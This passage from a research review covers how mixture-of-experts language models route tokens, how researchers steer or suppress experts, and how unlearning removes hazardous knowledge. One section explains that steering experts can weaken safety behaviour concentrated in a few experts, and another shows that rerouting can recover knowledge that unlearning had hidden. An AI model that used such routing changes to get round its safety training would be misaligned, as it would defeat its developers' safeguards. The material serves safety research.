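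The descriptions were often much narrower than a subject. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a scientific typesetting language. Another completes the rules of role-playing games, and an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are fine-grained task specialists, and that both sides of the 2024 dispute were partly right. The bracket expert, for example, works within one domain, LaTeX, but performs a small syntactic task there.

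A second language model tested each description by using it to distinguish ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of the model's picks that were correct with the share of correct passages it picked.

They also wrote new prompts from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. The router consistently chose the matching expert for these prompts, which is good evidence that the descriptions have some predictive value. The comparison prompts, written for other experts, are less informative because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token. The expert was absent in 80% of those cases, but any expert would be absent 87.5% of the time if the router used all experts equally.

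In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) gave Herbst and colleagues' labelling method a harder test. They sampled passages more widely instead of choosing those with the strongest activity, and made only 15% of them positive, which is close to how often an expert runs. The method then scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the easier test, because a scorer that always answers "active" gets 0.67 on the easier test and 0.26 on the harder one.

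Lasy and colleagues think the labels fail because each expert covers many unrelated topics. They found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose an expert, and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have one group, but the average was about 11, compared with 16.6 for randomly chosen features. One expert responded to both spices and a type of instruction in C code.

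As with superposition, combining recipes and C code in one expert may be useful to the model, because the two topics rarely appear together and so seldom interfere. Closely related topics would compete for the same neurons more often. The paper's own labelling method, which lists an expert's topics separately, scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Both scores are clear improvements, but much of the routing remains unexplained.

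The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An expert may do one thing strongly and many others weakly. Herbst and colleagues examine the strongest cases, which is a reasonable way to find out what an expert does best. But deleting the expert would also remove its weaker functions, so Lasy and colleagues' test is more relevant to control.

Herbst and colleagues also report that individual neurons are more specialised in experts than in dense models. But they tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, and inneratom-ai found that this kind of measurement can exaggerate selectivity. They also took the best result from any expert in any layer, and a mixture-of-experts model has many more candidates to choose from than a dense model.

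### Paths through several layers

Even if individual experts respond to a mix of things, the sequence of experts a token passes through may still be coherent. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the top-scoring expert in each layer. Some colons introduced a type in Python code, some introduced a phrase or list in ordinary prose, and some separated hours from minutes. Colons with the same use tended to follow similar paths, and the paths for the three uses were visibly different, even though the token was the same.

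To find out which information determines the path, Ye and colleagues split each hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W_r h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The router's scores depend only on $h_{\text{vis}}$. A router with 32 rows can respond to at most 32 independent directions in a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, so most of the state has no effect on the choice of expert in that layer. Across six models, however, the rest of the state predicted the next choice of expert better than $h_{\text{vis}}$ did. The experts and attention in each layer therefore seem to turn some of the information in the rest of the state into the signal that determines the next choice.

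In the middle layers, the visible part contained little information about a token's language or identity. Ye and colleagues then grouped about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text by their path through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words for sugar, cholesterol and fat in three languages.

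These groups are coherent partly because they are narrow. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, and tokens that agree on nine choices in a row are likely to be similar. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues applied an ordinary clustering algorithm to the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state, and at least 95% of the groups from each were interpretable. But groups from the blind part were nearly all repetitions of one token, while ten tokens from a visible-part group included 4.3 different ones on average. This difference is better evidence that routing groups different words by function.

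Paths are harder to use for control than for interpretation. An expert on the path for "overseas" is also on a vast number of others, so deleting that expert would affect them all. Forcing tokens onto a chosen path would avoid deletion, but it would still use experts that have other functions.

### Neurons that cross expert boundaries

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tried to reconcile these findings by looking at individual neurons. Their importance score for neuron $i$ of expert $e$ on texts from domain $d$ is:

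$$I_i^e(D_d) = \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D_d}\left[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2}\;\left\|w_i^e\right\|$$

Here $p^e(t)$ is the expert's gate weight for token $t$, or zero if the expert doesn't run, and $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation. The vector $w_i^e$ is what the neuron adds to the expert's output per unit of activation. Suppose a neuron is active on two tokens, with activations of 4 and 5 and gate weights of 0.5 and 0.2. The products are 2 and 1, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 2.24. If $w_i^e$ has length 3, the neuron's score is 3 × 2.24, or about 6.7. A neuron therefore scores highly if it makes large contributions in experts that the router uses for that domain.

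Zhou and colleagues applied the score to six models, using chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They split each domain's texts in half and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. The two halves of a domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different domains shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

The important neurons for a domain were concentrated in some experts, but those experts also contained important neurons for other domains. Zhou and colleagues counted an expert as "enriched" for a domain if it held significantly more than its expected share of the neurons selected only for that domain. On average, 13–23% of the experts in a layer were enriched for a given domain, and together they held 66–83% of its exclusive neurons. The router also sent enriched experts more tokens from their own domain, by 4–26 percentage points.

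Much of the 2024 disagreement arises because experts can partly specialise in a domain, enough to show in routing logs, and still process so much material from other domains that no clear boundaries emerge.

The results are less encouraging for deletion. Only 28–40% of a domain's important neurons were exclusive to it, and at most 83% of those exclusive neurons were in enriched experts. So at least about two-thirds of a domain's important neurons were also important to other domains or were in experts that didn't clearly favour it.

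Because the score includes the gate weight, part of the overlap within a domain reflects routing. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert runs, the median correlations between enrichment and routing preferences fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. Format also mattered, as multiple-choice and free-form texts with the same content shared only 35% of their important neurons on average. A developer who located medical knowledge using exam questions could therefore miss many of the neurons that matter when the model explains medicine in prose.

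Zhou and colleagues also compared successive checkpoints from OLMoE's training. The ranking of neurons by importance often changed noticeably, even though at most 5% of the routing traffic moved between experts. Experts can therefore change a good deal internally while the routing records stay nearly the same.

### How load balancing affects specialisation

How far experts specialise depends partly on how the developer balances their load. Suppose a model has four experts and runs one per token. Half its training text is mathematics, handled entirely by experts 1 and 2, and the other half is poetry, handled entirely by experts 3 and 4. The table shows the standard balancing penalty for this arrangement, assuming the router's average probability for each expert equals the share of tokens that expert receives.

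| Text included in the calculation | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and poetry together | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | α |
| Mathematics only | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2α |
| Poetry only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2α |

The experts are perfectly balanced over the whole training set. But if training calculates the penalty on one text at a time, the penalty doubles, and the router can reduce it only by sending some mathematics to the poetry experts and some poetry to the mathematics experts. More generally, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* that averaging a non-linear penalty over small batches does not give the penalty for the average traffic. Small batches therefore push the router to balance each batch separately.

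Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a geometric explanation. They write each hidden state in a batch as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is shared by the whole batch and $\xi_i$ is particular to one token. They prove, for a simplified penalty, that the router balances the traffic by giving $\mu$ the same score for every expert, so $\mu$ no longer affects the choice of expert. In a batch taken from a single mathematics text, $\mu$ would include much of what marks the text as mathematics, so the router would learn to ignore the subject. They haven't tested this by training models with different batch sizes.

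*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of text. The Amazon group trained 98 small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Each model had 32 experts and ran four per token, so each language could in principle have four experts to itself. The group measured specialisation as the share of an expert's tokens that came from its most common language, averaged over the experts and excluding tokens such as digits and punctuation.

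When training balanced expert use within each sequence, the models could specialise only by leaving some experts underused. Balancing over 64 sequences let them specialise while still using all their experts. The choice of balancing method made little difference. Capping the number of tokens each expert could accept, and leaving the excess unprocessed, prevented specialisation.

Falke and colleagues then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary training data. Balancing expert use over more sequences reduced prediction error, especially on mathematics and scientific papers, although the work was spread just as evenly across experts in every run. They take this as a sign of better specialisation, but they don't report what the experts in these models specialised in.

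The effect of balancing depends on how many sequences enter the calculation, which can be far fewer than the full training batch contains. According to Falke and colleagues, a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues pointed out that many public training frameworks balance only the tokens on one device, which often come from a single sequence. Some of the mixing in existing models may therefore be a side effect of how developers trained them.

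In the same setup, Falke and colleagues assigned tokens to experts by language. Sending every token to its language's experts gave worse results than letting the router learn. But when they assigned only the half of tokens whose language was easiest to identify, and let the router place the rest, prediction error was lower than with any learned router. So a developer can decide in advance what some experts will process without making the model worse, at least when the categories are as distinct as Thai and Hebrew.

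### The single expert as a unit of control

In models trained in the usual way, a single expert is a poor unit for controlling a subject, because it contains neurons for several subjects and each subject draws on many experts in every layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhou and colleagues' test marked about 21 of the 128 experts in a layer as enriched for a typical domain. A single expert may better match a very narrow function, such as closing LaTeX brackets, but few developers would need to control that.

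Groups of experts are the most practical alternative, provided the developer measures what else each group does. Selecting individual neurons allows finer choices, but a developer can do that in a dense model too, so the division into experts would add little. These studies sort text mainly by subject, language or form, which can't show whether routing also follows behaviours such as deception.

The balancing experiments suggest that mixed experts are partly a result of training choices. A developer who wanted to control a model through its experts would do better to separate them during training than to search for cleanly separated ones afterwards. The developer could start by balancing expert use over many texts at once.

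## Turning experts up or down while a model runs

Routing records show which experts run on a kind of text, but not whether those experts produce the model's behaviour on it. To test that, an experimenter has to change which experts run, or how much each contributes, and see how the behaviour changes. This is easy in a mixture-of-experts model because the router's choice depends on a short list of scores. The experimenter can change a few of them without altering the model's weights, and can undo the change at any time.

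### What a change to the scores does

After the router scores the experts, the experimenter raises or lowers the target experts' scores, and the model continues as if the router had produced the new scores. The hidden state that the selected experts receive stays the same.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the change. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and the top two run.

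| Change | Experts that run | Gate weights | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 0.73, 0.27 | (2.92, 0.54) |
| Move expert 1 to the bottom | 2 and 3 | 0.62, 0.38 | (1.13, 1.62) |
| Raise expert 4 by half a standard deviation of the scores | 1 and 2 | 0.73, 0.27 | (2.92, 0.54) |
| Move expert 4 just above the top score | 4 and 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | (0.99, 2.51) |
| Add 8 to expert 4's score | 4 and 1 | 0.99, 0.01 | (−1.96, 4.97) |

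The router originally gave expert 4 a probability of 3%. Increasing the expert's router score slightly leaves it unselected, a larger increase gives it half of the layer's output, and adding 8 gives it nearly all of the output. Adding 8 therefore replaces the layer's normal computation with the output of a single expert, though researchers describe all three changes as steering towards an expert.

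### Finding experts with paired prompts

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, developed a general method called SteerMoE. It starts from pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest. For each expert $i$ in each layer, they calculate how much more often it runs on the first input of the pairs than on the second:

$$\Delta_i = \Phi(i, D_1) - \Phi(i, D_2)$$

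$\Phi$ is the same frequency that Xu and colleagues computed from routing logs, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the sets of first and second inputs. The method encourages the first behaviour by promoting the experts with the most positive differences and suppressing those with the most negative ones. For every token, it sets the promoted experts' scores slightly above the highest score in the layer and the suppressed experts' scores slightly below the lowest.

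One target was faithfulness to a document, which means answering from a text in the prompt even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. Each pair contained the same question with and without a Wikipedia passage that answers it. Fayyaz and colleagues compared routing only on the tokens of the question, so differences in wording can't explain the result. They then suppressed 500 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50 of the 1,024 in OLMoE, and 100 of the 4,608 in gpt-oss-120b, where they also promoted five.

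The table gives the percentage of faithful answers before and after steering. MCTest, an ordinary reading test, was the control.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Answer missing from the document | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Document with altered facts | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| Altered trivia (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
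| One false sentence (MQuAKE) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| Control (MCTest) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

Faithfulness rose by an average of about 11 points in the first two models and 3 in OLMoE, while scores on the control, MCTest, barely changed. But MCTest questions also come with a passage, so a steered model could still do well on them even if it had become worse at answering from memory. A test without documents would be a better check for side effects.

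To find experts linked to safety, Fayyaz and colleagues followed the same harmful requests with either a stock refusal or a harmful answer, and compared routing on the two replies. They then steered each model towards refusal by promoting only 5 to 20 experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of safe responses to one set of jailbreak prompts (designed to get around safety training) rose from 7% to 27%. In Mixtral, the gains on four sets of harmful requests ranged from 3 to 14 percentage points. Other models had little room to improve, and gpt-oss-120b already gave safe responses to every request.

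These pairs are less well controlled than the faithfulness pairs, because a stock refusal differs from a harmful answer in wording and length as well as safety. The method may therefore have found experts for apologetic phrases. However, the steered models complied with all 100 harmless requests in a separate test, which would be surprising if the promoted experts simply produced refusals.

### Safety behaviour that depends on a few experts

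Turning experts up or down can also make a model less safe. Safety behaviour that depends on a few experts is therefore fragile, since any change to the routing might leave those experts out.

Ordinary safety training may create this weakness. According to *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training can reduce harmful answers by strengthening experts that are already safe, or by making the router more cautious, while leaving other experts uncorrected. The paper proposes finding the experts responsible for unsafe behaviour and retraining them directly. *SEAL* (2026) instead applies additional safety training to the shared experts, because they run regardless of routing.

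A developer controlling a model through its experts would want dangerous knowledge to be easy to separate from the rest of the model and safety behaviour to be hard to separate. An architecture that makes separation easier in general would help with the first goal but make the second harder to achieve.

### Experts for planning and thinking

In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) used SteerMoE's rule to shorten the long reasoning that some models write before answering. They added a control that changed the same number of other experts, because comparing a steered model with an unsteered one doesn't show whether this would have a similar effect. To choose the experts to steer, they had a language model label each sentence of the reasoning by its role, such as planning, carrying out a step or checking earlier work. They then identified the experts that ran more often than usual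 during each role, and used separate development problems to decide which ones to change.

Across four models and four benchmarks, steering reduced the number of generated tokens by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Steering random sets of experts of the same size made the output longer in 14 of 16 cases and often reduced accuracy. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the choice of experts rather than from disturbing the router in general.

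The labels were a poor guide to what the experts control. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppressing the experts associated with checking made the reasoning 5% longer, although it might have been expected to stop the model from checking its answer repeatedly. Suppressing 200 "planning" experts made the reasoning 22% shorter. This was useful, but the steered models still planned, so a developer who had suppressed these experts to remove planning would have failed. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng took 314 points in another model's reasoning, all after its first answer, and generated the next passage with and without steering. Without steering, the model's next plan was to wrap up in 23 cases and to try a new approach in another 23. With the planning experts suppressed, it was to wrap up in 68 cases and to try a new approach in 11.

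An earlier method, RICE, adjusted only two experts. In *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for experts in DeepSeek-R1 that usually ran on the marker that opens its reasoning, and seldom on the closing marker or the word "Alternatively". They called these "cognitive experts" but described the idea as hypothetical. Whenever the router selected one of the top two, they multiplied its gate weight by 64. As written, their formula doesn't rescale the other weights, so the expert's contribution becomes 64 times as large.

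Increasing the influence of two chosen experts raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 73.3% to 83.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 63.3% to 73.3% on the 2025 one. Each has 30 problems, so both gains amount to three more correct answers. Only the 2025 result is a fair test, because the experts and the multiplier were chosen using the 2024 problems. The 2024 scores also varied widely. Multiplying by 4 gave 83.3%, but multiplying by 8 gave 73.3%, the same as no intervention. Amplifying two random experts gave between 63.3% and 76.7%. At a multiplier of 512, accuracy fell to 46.7% with the two chosen experts and to zero with five. The experiment shows that a model can tolerate a large increase in two experts' influence, but it is weak evidence that those two organise its thinking.

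### Forcing tokens onto a chosen path

Ye and colleagues found that tokens with the same use tend to follow similar expert paths. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) then tested whether forcing tokens onto a path would make the model write the corresponding kind of text. Its main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects eight experts per token in each layer.

To build a path for religion, they ran tokens such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" through the model and recorded the top-scoring expert for each token in each layer. The expert recorded most often in a layer became that layer's target. While the model generated text, they added 8 to the target's score in each of 16 middle layers and let the router choose the other seven experts. This method directly changes only the routing, unlike RARE, which edits the hidden state while trying to keep the routing fixed. For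 comparison, they also used random paths, adding 8 to the score of one randomly chosen expert in each layer.

The first test used the kinds of colon that Ye and colleagues had compared. After a colon that introduces a type in Python code, the model normally writes a word such as "float". Athmaram and colleagues steered these colons, and the text that followed, onto the path of colons in clock times, this time across 32 layers. The share of digits in the output rose from 8.7% to 79.2%. Steering onto a random path gave 1.8%.

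This is a large and clear effect on the text itself. The paper reports a 44-fold increase in digits over the random path, but that path removed most of the digits the model would otherwise have written. Compared with the unsteered model, the increase was about ninefold. The steered model wrote the digits typical of text after such a colon, but they didn't form clock times. One continuation was "188108824081".

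For topics, Athmaram and colleagues built the path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the words that defined the path. Across 60 neutral openings such as "Let me tell you about", the religion path made English religious words 7.1 times as probable as a random path did, and words on a separate second list 12.4 times as probable. The effect was also larger than that of each of 30 random paths.

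However, the text hardly changed. The probability that the next token would be a religious word rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%. If the model sampled 20 tokens, each with a 0.83% chance of being a religious word, it would write at least one only about 15% of the time. For money, the other concept that responded strongly, the probability rose to 3.6 times the random level, but money words still made up about 1% of the generated text, no more than on a random path.

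Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits appear in the text because writing one digit makes the model more likely to write others. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 0.60, which supports this. They didn't run the same test for topics, and the low probabilities alone may explain why steering towards topics had so little effect.

Of nine concepts, only religion and money responded strongly to steering. Law responded weakly, with no effect on its separate word list. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time didn't respond reliably. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor how distinct they were from other concepts' words predicted whether steering would work, so a developer would have to test each concept.

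Some paths also had the wrong effect, so the intervention clearly wasn't selective for those concepts. The nature path multiplied the odds of religious words by about five, relative to a random path, and reduced the odds of nature words by a third. The law path raised the odds of religious words about as much as those of legal words.

Forcing an expert changes both which expert the model uses and how much gate weight that expert gets. In this model, the top-scoring expert normally has a gate weight of about 0.42, but adding 8 to the target expert's score raised its weight to about 0.96. The extra weight has a large effect. Adding 6 already ranked the clock-time expert first in every steered layer, yet going from 6 to 8 raised the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

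To separate the two explanations, Athmaram and colleagues forced either the religion experts or random experts into the selected set at various weights. The random experts never raised the probability of religious words above its unsteered level. The religion experts raised it to 3.45 times that level at a weight of 0.42, with a wide 95% interval of 1.4 to 9.8. On the separate word list, the interval included no effect. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. (The actual weights were somewhat higher, because the model rescaled them afterwards.)

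So it matters which experts are used, and how much it matters depends on their weight. But the experiment offers little evidence that these experts make a model write about religion in normal use, because many selected experts then have weights closer to 0.125 than to 0.42.

The religion result transferred poorly to other models. Compared with a random path, the probability of religious words was 3.2 times as high in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times as high in OLMoE and 0.2 times as high in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that steering works when a concept has its own path. Their results don't fit this very well, because steering worked better in Qwen1.5-MoE, where three of the six concepts they checked had their own paths, than in OLMoE, where all six did.

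The digit test failed completely in OLMoE at first. That model doesn't rescale its gate weights to add up to one, so the intervention had more than doubled the experts' total contribution. After Athmaram and colleagues corrected for this, the share of digits rose from 0.043 to 0.281, though only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The intervention was pushing the model well outside its normal behaviour, since the unsteered OLMoE would have given the steered text an average probability of about 0.3% per token, compared with 45% for its own text.

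**Removing one expert.** Athmaram and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these experts when it selects them without steering. They removed one target expert in one layer and compared the result with removing a similar expert that wasn't on the path. For religion, removing the target lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. For clock times, the unsteered probability was already 99.98%, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. The test can't distinguish an unimportant expert from one whose loss other parts of the model make up for, as later layers often do in dense models. The researchers haven't yet tried removing a whole path.

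### Experts with a single neuron

Removing one expert can have a clear effect when the experts are tiny. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models with about 80 million parameters and eight layers, each containing 1,024 experts with one hidden unit per expert. Their router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

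An expert this small can add only one direction to the hidden state, so a researcher can see which words it makes more likely without running the model. One expert, for example, favours the names of European capitals. About 15% of the experts had a single clear subject. Steering tokens towards an expert for words about time raised the probability of such words by a median of 321%. Ordinary routers allowed similar control, but researchers had to run examples through the model to find the right experts.

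Suppressing one time expert reduced the probability of time words by 34%, and suppressing one geography expert reduced the probability of geographical words by 23%. Suppressing random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because only about 12 of 1,024 experts run in a layer, so a random expert would usually not have run anyway. Suppressing another expert that the router had selected would be a better control.

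An expert in these models is essentially one neuron, whereas an expert in a large model can have thousands. The result is therefore evidence for control over neurons at least as much as for control over experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't assume that it will hold in large models. Steering was much weaker for legal and military words (about 20%), so they warn that content relevant to safety may be more spread out.

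### Experts for particular languages

The strongest removal results in a full-sized model come from experts tied to particular languages. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, identified experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that were used mostly for one language. They blocked one language's experts at a time, in the early, middle or late layers, and measured the effect on that language and the others. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on mathematics problems in eight languages.

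| Layers with barred experts | Accuracy, same language | Accuracy, other languages | Answers in the right language, same language | Answers in the right language, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −11.4 | −1.2 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Middle | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Late | −6.1 | −0.3 | −33.9 | −0.1 |

Barring experts in the early layers mainly affected whether the model understood the problem, and accuracy in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Barring experts in the late layers mainly affected which language the model answered in. When Chen, Cai and colleagues barred the late French experts, the share of French problems answered in French fell from 88% to 3.6%, yet accuracy on those problems rose slightly.

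This demonstrates selectivity much better than a single control benchmark would, because barring one language's experts served as the comparison for the others. But accuracy in English and Spanish barely changed in any condition, so a language doesn't always need the experts it uses almost exclusively. Language is also an unusually easy target, since the words themselves usually reveal the language.

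Promoting experts produced smaller effects. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found experts that three models used for English mathematics problems, and promoted them in the middle layers when the problems were in other languages. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points on mathematics, and by about one point or less on medical questions. Chen, Cai and colleagues used a similar method to make the routing for six languages more like the routing for English, and gained 1.9 points on average, mostly from Swahili.

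These gains depended on choosing the right layers. Bandarkar and colleagues found that promoting experts just outside the middle layers made the models worse, and that suppressing experts never improved performance. So a developer can't assume that promoting an expert will help, even when its role seems clear.

### Which of the four claims these experiments test

These experiments provide evidence about localisation and selectivity. Steering towards an expert shows that it can influence a behaviour, but localisation requires the behaviour to depend on that expert, which only removing or suppressing it can test. By that standard, the late-layer language experts are the best case so far. For religion, the evidence shows influence but not dependence. SteerMoE's faithfulness result shows that suppressing 500 experts, about 8% of those in Qwen3-30B-A3B, can change a behaviour, but this is far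 from showing that each behaviour has its own expert.

Researchers have to measure selectivity separately for each target, because the same method had a fairly specific effect for religion and the wrong effect for nature. Comparing the results with those from random experts is necessary but not sufficient. Measuring the effect on related behaviours, as the language study did, is more informative.

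None of this work tests whether experts can be assigned to behaviours, because in every case training had already determined what the experts did, and the researchers had to find the relevant ones afterwards. The work also does not test whether such control is durable, because changing scores leaves all of the model's parameters in place. A company that runs a model on its own servers could keep the intervention switched on, but anyone who runs the weights of an open model can leave it out without further training.

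## Deleting or retraining experts to remove knowledge

A developer who wants to remove knowledge from a model whose weights will be public has to change the parameters. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, the developer can delete some experts, or retrain either a few experts or the whole model to forget the material. Deleting an expert discards everything it does, while retraining to forget, which researchers call unlearning, aims to remove only the targeted knowledge.

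Unlearning uses two collections of text: a forget set with the material to remove, and a retain set that stands for everything the model should keep. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set, the second falls as it gets better at predicting the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, uses only the first term. RMU instead pushes the hidden states for unwanted text towards a random direction. Most of the studies below measure forgetting with WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and general ability with MMLU. Both use four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%.

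### How the router can mislead unlearning

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied four unlearning methods to two mixture-of-experts models and two dense ones. The mixture-of-experts models mostly lost more general ability than the dense models and less of the target knowledge. For example, gradient ascent lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 41.9% to 29.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.8% to 33.9%.

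Their explanation is that the choice of experts changes during training. At first, the forget set runs mainly through a few experts in each layer. Training then reduces the first term by sending this text to other experts. These experts never held the knowledge, but training damages them because they now process the text. The original experts no longer run on the topic, so they stop receiving updates and may retain the knowledge.

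A low score on the forget questions is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was erased. When Zhuang and colleagues trained only the routers, accuracy on those questions fell to 25.3% even though no expert had changed. MMLU accuracy also fell, to 29.8%, so the model was close to guessing on both.

Freezing the routers doesn't solve the problem, because their choices also depend on hidden states from earlier layers. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-30B-A3B. After RMU, roughly five of the eight experts chosen for general text were the same as before. Freezing the routers raised this to roughly six, but MMLU accuracy was no better (32%, compared with 35% without freezing). The paper's own method allows only router updates that leave the choice of experts on retain text almost unchanged, and it kept MMLU accuracy at 65% with similar forgetting.

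They also tested for hidden knowledge by making the unlearned models use the experts that the original model would have chosen. This raised accuracy on the forget questions from 26% to 37% for standard unlearning, and from 24% to 27% for their method, so rerouting had hidden some of the knowledge. The test could miss other hidden knowledge, because the restored experts receive hidden states that unlearning has altered.

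### Retraining a single expert

SEUF, Zhuang and colleagues' remedy, retrains one expert in the whole model, together with its row of the router. To choose it, they run a sample of the forget set through the model and compute an affinity score for each expert:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} m_i(x)$$

Here $D$ is the sample, $|D|$ is the number of texts in it, and $m_i(x)$ is the average of expert $i$'s gate weight $g_i$ over the tokens of text $x$, counting zero for tokens on which the expert doesn't run. The score is thus the expert's average gate weight on the topic. An extra term in the training objective then anchors the router to the chosen expert:

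$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_i (g_i - a_i)^2$$

The target $a_i$ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others in its layer. If the chosen expert has a weight of 0.61 and one other expert has 0.22, the term is 0.39² + 0.22², or about 0.20. If the router drops the chosen expert and gives two others weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the term rises to 1.34.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and on MMLU. SEUF works with any unlearning method. The last row shows the results of applying RMU to one randomly chosen expert.

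| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Gradient ascent with SEUF | 29.9 | 50.1 | 27.0 | 51.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU, random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

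SEUF preserves far more general ability while changing only 0.06% of the parameters. The anchor may contribute little to preserving that ability. Without it, SEUF removed facts about real people from DeepSeek-V2-Lite just as completely, and MMLU accuracy was only half a point lower.

These results don't show that the chosen expert held the knowledge. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, retraining a random expert produced slightly more forgetting than retraining the chosen one. That model has 1,664 routed experts, and Zhou and colleagues found that a domain's important neurons are spread over many experts in every layer. More likely, the retrained expert adds something to the hidden state that disrupts how later layers process the topic. Hase and colleagues similarly found that editing a fact can succeed in a layer where the fact isn't stored.

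### Protecting an expert's other work

The retain set can protect an expert only through the retain tokens that reach it. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, show the consequence by writing out the gradient that one expert receives:

$$\nabla L = -p^f\,\bar{g}^f + \lambda\,p^r\,\bar{g}^r$$

The expert runs on a share $p^f$ of forget tokens and a share $p^r$ of retain tokens, and $\bar{g}^f$ and $\bar{g}^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert runs on 40% of forget tokens but only 4% of retain tokens. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the average gradients are equally large, the pressure to forget is ten times as strong as the pressure to retain. Setting $\lambda$ to 10 would balance the two for this expert, but it would put too much weight on retention for an expert that runs on 40%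 of both.

TRACE uses a standard outlier rule to select every expert that runs unusually often on the forget set, and keeps all other experts fixed. It gives more weight to retain tokens that use the selected experts, so that training to retain knowledge affects these experts about as much as training to forget.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, a standard method that uses both terms of the objective left MMLU accuracy at 23.0%. Retraining only the selected experts left it at 57.3%, and also reweighting the retain tokens raised it to 58.2%, close to the original 59.5%. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same three methods gave 37.2%, 53.4% and 55.4%. Most of the benefit on these tests came from limiting which experts could change, and reweighting added one or two points.

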